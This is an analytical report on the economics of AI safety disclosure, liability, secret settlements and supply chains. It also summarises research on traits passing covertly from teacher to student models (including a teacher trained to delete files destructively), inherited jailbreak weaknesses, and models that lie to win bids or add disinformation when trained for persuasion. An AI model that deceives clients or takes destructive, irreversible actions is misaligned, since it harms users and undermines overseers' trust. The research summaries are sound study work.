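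The firms that know about a harm of 40 earn 73.33 because buyers can't tell them from firms that know nothing. The ignorant firms earn less as a result, since they would get 80 if they could prove their ignorance. Polinsky and Shavell assume that they can't, because a private auditor can't establish that a firm has no test result somewhere. Yet mandatory disclosure works only to the extent that the state can find out what a firm knows. Polinsky and Shavell admit some tension between assuming that the state can do this and assuming that an auditor can't, but reply that the state can compel testimony and demand documents.

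Testing has no value under mandatory disclosure here because all buyers value the product alike, so they all buy it whatever the test shows, and only the price changes. If some buyers value the product less than others, good news can also bring in new customers. Suppose half the buyers value the product at 100 and half at only 52. A firm that hasn't tested does best by charging 80 and selling to the first group, which earns it 40 per potential buyer. If it proves its product harmless, it can charge 52, sell to everyone and earn 52. If it reveals a harm of 40, it charges 60, sells to half and earns 30. Testing therefore earns 41 on average, so it's worth 1 under mandatory disclosure. Under voluntary disclosure, a silent firm earns 36.67, and testing is worth 7.67.

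This affects which rule is better. If half the firms can test at a cost of 5 per potential buyer, they will test under voluntary disclosure but not under mandatory disclosure. The net benefit to society, which is what buyers gain from the product minus harm and testing costs, is then 44 per potential buyer under the voluntary rule and 40 under the mandatory one. The voluntary rule is better here because people in the second group can buy products known to be harmless. In the first example the mandatory rule is better, because the tests change nobody's purchase and the money spent on them is wasted. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either rule can be better, but they could find no simple condition for when each is.

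The well-known objection that disclosure laws discourage firms from looking for defects is therefore sound. But in this model, the only benefit of letting firms keep quiet is that they report more good news. Voluntary disclosure never warns anyone about a particular dangerous product. The objection is therefore a weak argument for secrecy about defects in AI models, because many tests are meant to find out whether a model is too dangerous to release.

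### Defects that a firm could fix

Polinsky and Shavell assume that firms can learn about a harm but can't remove it. AI developers can retrain a model, add a filter or delay the release, which changes the comparison.

When repairs are cheap, a duty to disclose doesn't discourage testing. If a firm in the first example can remove the harm for 10, then under mandatory disclosure it will fix the harm if it finds it and keep 90. Testing therefore yields 100 or 90, an average of 95, against 80 without a test, so it's worth 15. Under voluntary disclosure the firm will also fix the harm, since 90 is more than it could get by keeping quiet. Only firms that haven't tested stay silent, so buyers pay silent firms 80, and testing is again worth 15.

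If the repair costs 30, it is still worth making because it prevents a harm of 40. A firm that must disclose the defect will repair it and keep 70, which is more than the 60 it would get for the harmful product. But a firm that may keep quiet can earn 73.33 without fixing anything, so it leaves the defect in. Testing is worth 13.33 to this firm and only 5 to the one that must disclose, so fewer firms look for the defect under mandatory disclosure, but those that find it remove it. Secrecy is therefore more worrying when defects are expensive to repair, because it affects whether a firm repairs the product as well as what buyers know.

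### Who pays for the harm

Who loses money when a product does harm depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it was careless. Polinsky and Shavell assume that courts set the standard of care at the ideal level. Firms then meet the standard because that's cheaper than paying damages, and they owe nothing for the harm that still occurs. Buyers bear that harm, just as they did without liability, so silence about bad news remains profitable and all the earlier results still hold.

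This model covers care in making the product. It leaves out that courts could also treat a failure to test as careless, which would give firms a reason to look for defects. But a written test result can become evidence that a firm knew about a danger. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, reports that insurers and policyholders trying to limit their liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers. The findings of an investigation are then kept secret so that they can't be used to prove negligence. The paper cites evidence of this from cyber insurance and predicts the same for AI. It proposes a government database with anonymous reporting, and laws that assign liability more clearly.

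Under strict liability a firm pays for the harm however careful it was. Buyers in the first example then pay 100 for any product, tested or not, because the firm will compensate them for any loss. A firm that hasn't tested expects to pay 20 in damages and keeps 80. A firm that has tested keeps 100 or 60. These figures match the mandatory column of the table. Buyers have no use for the information, so a firm gains nothing by hiding it and the disclosure rule makes no difference.

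Under strict liability, a firm that knows its product is dangerous expects to pay more in damages. If demand slopes downward, it charges a higher price, so some people don't buy. Without liability and with voluntary disclosure, only good news affected what people bought. But strict liability doesn't make firms test more than mandatory disclosure does. In the example with two groups of buyers, testing is again worth 1.

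If buyers can protect themselves, for instance by taking a drug only with meals, a strictly liable firm even has a reason to publish bad news about its product. Precautions are a nuisance, so they lower what buyers will pay, while injuries leave the firm owing damages. The firm therefore wants buyers to take the amount of care that keeps its combined losses lowest. This works only if careless buyers lose their claim to compensation, since otherwise they have no reason to take care. An AI developer in that position would want to tell a hospital which questions its model answers badly.

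Strict liability has these effects only when the firm can pay and victims can collect. Suppose a firm can cover only a quarter of the harm. Buyers then worry about the other three quarters, and hiding bad news becomes profitable again. In the first example, testing would be worth 10 under voluntary disclosure and nothing under mandatory disclosure, a gap three quarters as large as the original.

Polinsky and Shavell's model leaves out harm to outsiders. Since the price doesn't reflect such harm, a firm without liability has no reason to find out about it, whatever the disclosure rule. The model also leaves out rivalry between firms. Each firm makes a different product, so one firm's findings give no information about another's product.

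### Settling in secret

Even under strict liability, a victim usually has to prove that the product caused the harm, which is easier if they know about other victims. Firms can keep victims from learning about each other by settling each claim on condition that the victim keeps quiet. Daughety and Reinganum (2005), in *Secrecy and Safety*, report that lawyers consider such agreements routine in product cases. Their examples include the placement of General Motors' fuel tanks and the painkiller Zomax.

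The model has one firm and two periods. At the start the firm pays *t* for a production technology without knowing how safe it is. Safety is the chance that a unit of the product does no harm, and its average over all technologies is *μ*. The firm sells to *N* buyers, some of whom get hurt, and learns from their complaints how safe its technology is. It then either keeps the technology for the second period or pays *t* again for a new one of unknown safety.

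Each injury causes a total loss *L*, which consists of the harm itself plus the expected cost to both sides of settling the claim. If all settlements are open, the public knows the technology's safety too, and the firm replaces the technology when its safety is below

*μ* − *t* / (*N* × *L*)

The firm will keep a technology that is somewhat worse than average, because a new one costs money. The shortfall it accepts is smaller if it has more customers or if injuries are more costly. *L* includes the part of the harm that victims never recover in court, because buyers who expect to bear a loss pay less for the product.

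Secrecy makes it harder for victims to prove their case, so fewer claims are settled and *L* falls. The firm then accepts a lower level of safety before it replaces the technology. Suppose an injury costs 100, settling a claim costs the two sides a combined 40, and victims can prove their case 75% of the time if settlements are open and 25% of the time if they are secret. *L* is then 130 with open settlements and 110 with secret ones. If the average safety is 0.9 and a new technology costs 13 per buyer, the firm replaces any technology with safety below 0.80 when settlements are open, but only those below 0.78 when they are secret.

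The gap is small because buyers in this version of the model know that settlements are secret and infer the product's safety from its price. The firm therefore pays for the harm to them one way or another, and secrecy saves it only legal costs. If every product sells at the same price, buyers can't infer safety from price, and the firm keeps an even worse technology.

Harm to bystanders also widens the gap, because bystanders who can't prove their case get nothing and their loss doesn't lower the price. In the example, adding one bystander for every buyer, with the same risk of injury and the legal costs split equally, moves the two thresholds to 0.84 and 0.81. Both are too low, since the firm ignores the losses bystanders fail to recover. Secrecy is therefore most useful to a firm whose product harms bystanders in ways that are hard to prove.

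Secrecy also changes which products people buy. A firm with a safer technology charges more, but buyers are wary of high prices because a less safe firm would also like to charge high prices. Safer products therefore sell less often than they would if everyone knew how safe each product was. This lowers the average safety of the products sold, even when secrecy has no effect on lawsuits. The average can also fall from the first period to the second, although the firm has had a chance to replace a bad technology.

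Secret settlements make buyers wary, which reduces a firm's sales, so the firm may prefer openness and even pay for it. Openness leads to more successful claims and more spending on new technology, but it avoids the lost sales. The firm chooses openness if open settlements would raise its profit by more than the price of an auditor whom buyers trust. When secrecy doesn't weaken victims' cases, openness always raises the firm's profit before the auditor's fee. The gain shrinks as openness makes more cases provable, and it can become a loss, in which case the firm would refuse even a free audit.

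Some measures affect this choice in unexpected ways. A cap on damages makes the firm more willing to pay for openness, because buyers become warier. Liability to bystanders can make the firm less willing, because it somewhat reassures buyers, who then have less need to protect themselves by holding back from buying.

Daughety and Reinganum cite General Electric as a precedent. In its rivalry with Westinghouse, it hired an accounting firm to vouch for its pricing policy on turbines. But that audit concerned prices, and the two companies used the policy to stop undercutting each other. Daughety and Reinganum observed in 2005 that few firms, if any, had committed to openness about safety, and they thought consumers were only beginning to notice how common secret settlements were. Both observations suggest that consumers were not yet wary enough to discipline firms much.

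### Secrecy between competitors

*Secrecy and Safety* models a single seller, so it can't show whether competition would punish a firm for hiding defects. *Competition and Confidentiality* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2004) models two rival firms selling similar products, each either safe or less safe. Buyers differ in which brand they prefer. If settlements are open, everyone knows how safe both products are, but if they are secret, each firm knows only its own product's safety and buyers have to judge safety by price.

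The paper focuses on cases where a safe product costs more to make and sell, even after subtracting the damages it avoids. A safe firm then shows that it's safe by charging a price so high that a less safe firm wouldn't gain by charging the same. The high price convinces buyers but also sends many of them to the rival.

This effect can be strong. In an illustrative example using the paper's formulas, a failure costs the buyer 100 and nobody can sue. The safe product fails 20 percentage points less often and costs 8 more to make. Buyers' brand preferences are spread evenly, from 20 in favor of one brand to 20 in favor of the other, and each firm is equally likely to be safe. When buyers know which product is safe, a safe firm facing a less safe rival gets 60% of the market. When they have to infer safety from the price, the safe firm charges about 36 more than its rival for safety worth 20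 to a buyer, and its share drops to 11%.

The average product sold is then less safe, although no firm has cut anything. The firms may prefer secrecy. High prices from one firm allow the other to charge more too, so secrecy softens competition. With these numbers, a firm that doesn't yet know whether its product will be safe expects to earn 10.2 per buyer in the market if safety is public and 18.1 if it's secret. Only a safe firm with a less safe rival does worse under secrecy. Secrecy raises expected profits when brand preferences are strong enough or when products are very likely to be safe. A monopolist would prefer openness if secrecy did little to weaken lawsuits, but two competitors in the same situation may both prefer secrecy.

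Competition therefore doesn't necessarily expose defects, and the firms in a market may have a common interest in keeping safety hard to judge. But if safer products cost less overall because they avoid so many claims, a safe firm would show its safety with a *low* price, and the authors expect secrecy to reduce profits, though they don't prove it. They also find that a slightly higher minimum safety level narrows the price gap, moves sales back to the safe firm and makes society better off. However, the model treats a firm's safety as a matter of luck, so it doesn't show whether firms would cut their safeguards if they could choose.

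Competitors can also learn from what a firm tells its customers, which is why laboratories in Ding's model withhold some safety warnings. Neither strict liability nor sceptical buyers would remove that reason to withhold them. In the model, though, if a laboratory's only reward for warning people is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, its voluntary warnings reduce the expected risk of an accident, even when they lead the rival to speed up. Otherwise the laboratory wouldn't have issued them. Paying laboratories to report can remove that guarantee, since some may then issue a warning for the money.

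## How defects pass from model developers to the products built on them

A travel agency wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about their bookings. It rents a general model from an AI developer, trains it further on its own customer conversations and puts it on its website. A customer asks whether she can cancel her hotel room, and the chatbot gives her wrong legal advice. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses a chatbot like this to illustrate the AI supply chain from upstream provider to downstream firm. Each party sees a different part of the problem:

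| | Role | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| **Provider** | Trains the general model | Its training data and all its test results, but little of how the agency uses the model |
| **Agency** | Adapts the model and sells trips with it | The chatbot's answers and customers' complaints, but not the provider's unpublished tests |
| **Customer** | Relies on the answer | One answer, which may look fine |
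| **Hotel** | Has to deal with the cancellation | A refund demand, with no sign that a chatbot prompted it |

A fault in a general model may reach every agency that rents it, much as many car makers fitted the same defective airbag inflators from Takata. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found too little public information about how models are tested before release and what effects they have afterwards.

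### Who pays for a safer chatbot

Bad advice costs the agency money through fines or a damaged reputation, so it has some reason to want a safer chatbot. Tsoy models how much safety this produces when one provider serves several competing agencies. In the main version, the provider isn't liable for accidents and cares about safety only because agencies will pay more for a safer model. The moves come in this order:

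1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect and train on.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the access fee.
3. Each agency decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The agencies compete for customers by choosing how much to sell.

In a simple case of the model, an agency's cost per sale is

*a* + *b* / (*k* + √*n*)

Here *n* is the provider's safety data and *k* is the agency's own. The formula takes the square root of *n* because the provider's data fit the agency's customers less well and so count for less. The term *a* covers ordinary costs and the accidents that no amount of data would prevent, and *b* sets how expensive it is to have too little data. The first batches of data prevent many accidents and later ones prevent few. An agency therefore has a target for *k* + √*n*, and it adds enough of its own data to make up what the provider's data leave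 missing.

Suppose there are five agencies with fairly similar products, and *b* is such that each has a target of 50. Tsoy's formulas give 33 as the target that maximises the industry's total profit. The agencies aim higher because they are taking business from each other. When an agency gains 100 by reducing its accident costs, its rivals lose 57 in profit, and it ignores their loss.

The first main result is that competition makes the downstream firms spend more on safety than they would jointly choose, contrary to the race-to-the-bottom scenario. But their joint choice maximizes industry profit, which is a low standard. If customers' gains from the trips they buy also count, the best target in this example is 52, slightly above what the market delivers, even before counting direct harm to customers from accidents. Adding competitors can also reduce safety. With two agencies instead of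 five, each would aim for about 60, because each would sell more and so save more by making every sale safer.

The second result is that the provider collects too little safety data, because the data help all five agencies but its fees bring in only part of the benefit. Suppose a batch of data costs the provider 1 and an agency 8, the agencies pay a flat subscription, and each negotiation splits the gains evenly. The provider then collects 100 batches, although 400 would be best for the industry. Each agency makes up the difference by collecting 40 batches instead of 30. The chatbots are just as safe, but the provider has saved 300 and the agencies have together spent 400 more. The agencies would happily pay the provider to do the extra work, but each negotiates separately, after the provider has chosen how much to collect.

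So the provider's underinvestment doesn't necessarily make the final product less safe, as long as the agencies know about it. They do in the model, because they see *n* before they negotiate. If they couldn't see it, the provider would be in the position of Akerlof's car sellers and have no reason to do extra safety work. The model is therefore of little use for understanding hidden defects. It also covers only everyday errors that more data can reduce, and Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

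An appendix considers several competing providers. If agencies find it hard to switch, competition lowers fees and leaves safety investment unchanged. But these providers gain nothing by releasing a model sooner, whereas early release is the main temptation in the scenario. Shifting part of the existing liability from the agencies to the provider also changes only the fees, because the provider charges the agencies more to cover it.

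### How a weak rule can backfire

The simplest model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) has one developer and one downstream firm. The developer sets the technology's initial level of safety, and the firm can raise it further. Safer products earn more revenue, which the two share. Each party's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so adding twice as much safety costs four times as much.

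With equal revenue shares and the paper's simplest numbers, the outcomes are:

| Minimum safety required | Developer adds | Firm adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| **0.49 from the firm** | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| **0.50 from the developer, 1 from the firm** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

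A rule that requires slightly less safety than the market already provides can make the final product less safe, because the developer stops doing safety work once the rule guarantees that the firm will do it instead. By the same formulas, a minimum of 0.38 would bring final safety down to 0.38. A minimum above 0.50 can't backfire in this way. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the downstream firm backfires however the two companies split the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

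The outcome in the last row of the table is better for everyone, including both companies. They can't reach it through a simple promise, because once the developer has done its part, the firm earns more by doing less than it agreed. Binding rules on both companies remove that incentive.

Tsoy finds no such backfiring and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler model of costs and less detailed treatment of bargaining and competition. The costs determine how a downstream firm responds when the developer does less. Without rules, the firm in Laufer and colleagues' model adds 0.25 whatever the developer does, so if the developer cuts its effort, the final product gets worse and the developer loses revenue. A legal minimum changes this by forcing the firm to fill the gap. The agencies in Tsoy's model fill the gap up to their own target even without a minimum. A minimum below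 that target therefore changes nothing, and a higher one raises safety, though a very strict one may make the agencies give up the chatbot.

Which theoretical model is closer to reality depends on whether businesses that buy AI models notice poor safety work and can repair it. A travel agency can teach a chatbot its cancellation rules, but it would have much more trouble repairing a tendency it doesn't know the underlying model has.

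### What a student model picks up from its teacher

Companies often make a cheaper model through distillation, which means training it (the student) on the outputs of a stronger model (the teacher). *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) reported that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data with no apparent connection to that trait.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) largely follows an earlier experimental design. In that design, researchers instruct a teacher model to love wolves, for example, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, train a student model on 10,000 of the remaining lists, and ask the student for its favourite animal. In one of the paper's tests, the share of answers naming a wolf rose from 9% to 50%.

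But the effect was fragile. When the opening instructions in the test differed from those in training, the share was only 13% to 20%. The effect vanished when training adjusted all of the student's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) instead of a small add-on, a method called LoRA that needs less computation. Nief and colleagues didn't find the effect in the model Llama 3.1. They couldn't explain the stronger effects that Cloud and colleagues had seen in OpenAI's models, because OpenAI doesn't reveal how its service trains them.

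Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for some of these limits in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that instructing the teacher to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, and that the student learns a similar shift. Other models represent the same concept differently, so they can learn little of the trait from the numbers. Even within one model, some traits don't correspond to a usable direction, and these didn't pass to the student. This was true of four of the 16 animals tested in one model.

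*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that when a teacher model prefers owls and its student starts naming owls, the student may have learned only the concept of owls and not the preference for them.

### Unsafe habits

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested whether a harmful habit could pass from a teacher model to a student model. They trained the teacher to delete files and accounts when milder options were available. The teacher then produced 400 examples of safe work, such as reading files and writing reports. They removed every example that mentioned deletion or anything like it and trained the student on the rest.

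They gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file. When teacher and student started from the same model, the student's first choice was a destructive action in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. In a more realistic test, where the student could look into the problem before acting, it irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of attempts, compared with 6.4% for the original model. A comparison with students of a harmless teacher showed that distillation itself caused some of the increase in the first test, but not in the second.

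Three repetitions of the first test gave rates from 8.8% to 59.8%. The filter removed nearly two thirds of the biased teacher's examples but almost none of the harmless teachers' examples. A company that checked what its filter discarded would have had a strong hint that something was wrong with the teacher.

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained student models on a teacher model's correct answers to science and reasoning questions, which is closer to ordinary commercial practice. They made two versions of the teacher, one more willing than the other to accept a risk of human harm in pursuit of a goal. They then tested the students on business decisions where the profitable choice could hurt people. One student avoided harm in 59% of cases after learning from the more cautious teacher and in 31% after learning from the other. For a student from a different company's model family, the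 figures were 52% and 28%.

Anyone choosing between the two teachers could not have distinguished them with the usual tests. They scored almost the same on knowledge and reasoning, and training had not significantly changed how often either complied with harmful requests. Safety training after distillation did not reliably fix the problem either. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, made the students avoid harm less often. Preference optimisation, in which a model learns which of two answers is better, made them avoid it more often, but the harm-accepting teacher's student still avoided it less often than the unmodified teacher's student.

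Transfer was much weaker from a second teacher, made by Mistral, and one of its three students showed little difference. The teachers also did not consistently change how often students refused harmful requests. Tang and Yen found that about 2% of the positions in the teachers' text, often ordinary words or formatting, accounted for a good part of the effect. Leaving these out of the training reduced the gap by 59% in one student and 29% in another. The effect crossed model families here, whereas effects carried by number lists mostly do not. This may mean that ordinary prose contains more information about a teacher's tendencies than numbers do.

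A student can pick up a tendency without seeing the teacher's text. In another of Tang and Yen's tests, the teacher only scored answers that the students had written, and the students still moved towards the teacher's attitude to harm. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested 48 combinations of conditions in which an AI judge scored a student's work, and established that the judge's trait passed to the student in 17 of them.

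In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the trait and deliberately gave it to the teacher. The results show that a defect can survive filtering and retraining, as the last step of the scenario requires, but they don't measure how often defects spread this way when developers leave them in by accident or to save money.

### Weaknesses from a shared base

The travel agency's chatbot can inherit a fault without distillation because it is the provider's model with some further training (fine-tuning). *One Leak Away* (2025) found that fine-tuned models inherit their base model's weaknesses to jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get around a model's safety training. Competing companies' products can therefore share a weakness if they are built on the same base model.

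Fine-tuning can also create defects, so the provider isn't always responsible for a fault in the chatbot. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) examined a model that its developers had fine-tuned for computer security work. Fine-tuning improved its performance on familiar inputs but also introduced blind spots that standard tests didn't reveal. The paper recommends comparing the adapted model with the original before release and testing most heavily where the two differ.

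That comparison is good at finding faults the agency introduced. A fault already in the original will usually appear in both versions, so the comparison won't flag it. To catch inherited faults, the agency has to test the finished chatbot directly for dangerous behaviour, or the provider has to tell it what to look for. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) similarly recommends that companies distilling from someone else's model run safety tests designed to provoke failures, even when the training data look harmless.

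## Experiments with people and AI models under competition

The theoretical models in the earlier sections assume that everyone knows the payoffs and chooses what serves them best. Researchers can check how people actually choose by running experiments in which they set the rewards, decide what each player can see, and record what happens.

### Racing against a visible rival

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

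Unsafe moves also earned more points immediately. An Unsafe move earned 2.4 points against a Safe move and 2 against an Unsafe one, while a Safe move earned 1 and 0.6 respectively. However, the winner risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Tied players faced the same risk, and losers faced none.

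In a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules, a player could expect to earn:

| | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both always Safe** | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| **Both always Unsafe** | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| **One Unsafe move against a rival who is always Safe** | 109 | 103 | 99 |

With a maximum risk of 60% or 90%, the game is a race to the bottom. Two Safe players do much better than two Unsafe ones, but a player can beat a rival who stays Safe with a single Unsafe move. With a maximum of 10%, the players would jointly choose to be Unsafe, so that version doesn't fit the definition.

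Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses, recording them publicly before collecting data. They expected people to play Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and people's taste for gambles to predict how often they played Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups, and their taste for gambles did not predict how often they did so.

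The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time, but the comparison with the other groups is unreliable because the groups differed in nationality. About 69% of players in the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group. An analysis that adjusted for nationality and other personal characteristics found no significant effect of the maximum risk.

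Fernández Domingos and Han then explored how people's choices depended on the race so far, using 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. The coefficient was about 0.6, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8. A player who otherwise had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe would have a 65% chance after an Unsafe move by the rival.

The effect of falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, a player's odds of playing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis excluded the player's first move of the race. For players who had just played Unsafe, the estimate points slightly the other way, with leaders more likely to play Unsafe again.

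An exploratory finding is a good reason to run another experiment, but not much more. A preregistered test gives researchers one attempt with a known chance of a false alarm. But once they have seen the data, they can look for many patterns, and some will seem significant by luck.

The response to the rival is still more credible than a stray correlation, because it appears in every version of the main analysis that includes the rival's last move. It also resembles how people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both would do better by cooperating. Many people in that game copy their opponent's last move. But in the type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered, the coefficient falls to 0.28 and narrowly misses statistical significance. Neither analysis shows that one player's move caused the other's,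 because each move depends on the whole race before it. Pairing people with a computer that chose its moves at random would test for a causal effect directly.

### AI models in the same race

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the models' rates of Unsafe play ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe 22% and 33% of the time. Humans played Unsafe 56% of the time, close to GPT-5.4-nano's 54%.

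But similar averages can come from different play. When the researchers sorted the games by eleven common patterns, human players showed all eleven, while about half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none. Each model also tended to repeat itself much more than people did.

Not all the models followed their rivals either. In a statistical analysis of what best predicted the next move, the rival's last move carried 48% of the weight for humans and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4% for GPT-5-nano, whose moves depended more on the distance between the players. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe in nearly every round when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. They all raced under the same rules, so the rules alone don't determine whether one player's cut leads to another's.

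Describing the company's executive in the instructions as risk-loving rather than risk-averse raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In races with three to five players, GPT-5.4-nano responded so strongly to this description that being ahead or behind made little further difference.

It's also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in a small older model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and expected payoffs 17% of the time. The seven main models may well do better, but the researchers didn't run this test on them.

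### Training a model to win customers

In the race game, players choose openly between Safe and Unsafe. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied a less deliberate case, in which a model becomes less honest as a developer trains it to win customers. They had two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions, and a simulated audience of 20 people chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning version. In a second training method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

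The paper's headline results are:

| Setting | Gain | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| **Sales** | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| **Elections** | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| **Social media** | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour |

The gains were measured in contests between the trained model and its untrained version. A gain of 6.3% in sales, for instance, means simulated buyers preferred the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time. The side effects appeared even though the models had instructions to stay faithful to the source.

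To measure deception, El and Zou gave the source material and the finished text to another model, GPT-4o. For sales, GPT-4o judged whether the pitch involved an unfair or deceptive practice, a phrase from American consumer law. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description didn't mention the material. For disinformation, GPT-4o checked whether the text contained any figure that wasn't in the source. One article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and a trained model wrote that there had been 80. This test misses false claims that don't contain numbers. People who checked 100 of GPT-4o's verdicts mostly agreed with it, although it was less reliable at judging whether text encouraged harmful behaviour.

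The percentages are relative increases from low starting rates, so they look more dramatic than the absolute changes. The 14.0% increase in deceptive sales pitches was from 2.28% of all pitches to 2.60%, and the 188.6% increase in disinformation was from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. Some of the headline results also pair figures from different training runs. The 6.3% increase in sales came from a run in which deception rose by only 5.7%, and the 14.0% increase in deception came from a run in which sales rose by 5.9%. Similarly, the gain in votes comes from Llama, but the side effects listed beside it come from Qwen.

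There were exceptions. Disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5% after training. When El and Zou used a different simulated audience, deceptive marketing and populist rhetoric increased again, but on average disinformation in campaign statements didn't change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

In the sales setting, the additional deception can't explain much of the increase in sales. Training made about three more pitches in every thousand deceptive. Even if each of those had won a sale that it would otherwise have lost, they would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9 percentage points. A company could probably discard the flagged pitches and keep nearly all of the gain, unless GPT-4o missed many subtler exaggerations. The deception therefore looks more like a side effect of training than a requirement for higher sales. Still, the results show that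 a developer can introduce such a defect without choosing to, and wouldn't notice it by measuring only sales.

The result is also limited because the buyers were simulated by a language model, GPT-4o-mini, playing characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Unlike real customers, they couldn't look up a product, return it when it turned out not to be silicone, or warn anyone else, so the simulation leaves out most of what might make a false claim unprofitable. El and Zou did ask real people to choose between pitches from the trained and untrained versions of Llama. Participants preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, which is very close to the simulated result and good evidence that the persuasiveness carries over to humans. But they never received a product either, so their choices don't show whether they would punish a lie.

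### Bidding for a contract

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave AI models a stronger incentive to lie. Two models bid for a contract, and a third, playing the client, chose between them using only what they said. In one scenario, the client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder is within the budget but needs 21 days, and the other can meet the deadline but charges at least $6,500. An auditor model that knew the truth about both bidders counted their false claims.

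When the instructions neither allowed nor forbade lying, the six models tested made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of their bids. After each model reviewed how a session had gone and rewrote its own strategy, they did so in 90% to 98%. The share of GPT-5's statements that contained a falsehood rose from 64% to 78%, and its success rate rose from 6% to 48%.

The success rates are hard to interpret, though. The client was instructed to pick one of the two bidders, so the average success rate should be 50%, but no model won more than 12% of the time in either bidding position before revising its strategy.

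Ying and colleagues also conclude that deception carries over to new situations better than honesty does. In a smaller test, they advised some models to deceive and others to win honestly. On unfamiliar contracts, the Qwen model won every time after advice to deceive and 67% of the time after advice to win honestly. But both groups bid dishonestly. The basic instructions still permitted deception, and models given the honest advice still lied in about 40% of their statements. Two of them made more false claims per session than models without any advice, about 5.3 compared with 3.7. Neither group could truthfully offer what the client wanted.

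The experiment supports the narrower claim that revising its strategy won't make a model honest if the only feedback it gets is whether it won and nobody checks its claims. AI developers are in a similar position when customers can't check their safety claims, but they also face journalists, outside testers and repeat customers.

### Buyers choosing among good and bad AI

Whether a company loses sales by weakening a safeguard depends on what buyers notice. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* tested this with 330 people, who checked skin images for cancer, assessed loan applications, and tried to spot fake hotel reviews. In each of 30 rounds, they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, or "lemons", were right 15% of the time. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten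 systems were lemons.

Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the lemons. A label like this works well only when lemons are scarce:

| | 3 lemons in 10 | 6 lemons in 10 | 9 lemons in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance that a randomly picked system is right** | 68% | 45% | 23% |
| **The same, picking only among high labels** | 81% | 65% | 34% |
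| **Measured effect of labels, in extra correct answers out of ten** | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 (not significant) |

The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. With six lemons, people could therefore expect to do better by using AI only if they had the label. Labels didn't lead people to use AI significantly more often, but people with labels picked better systems when they used it. With six lemons, this improvement made up for nearly all the harm done by doubling the number of lemons from three.

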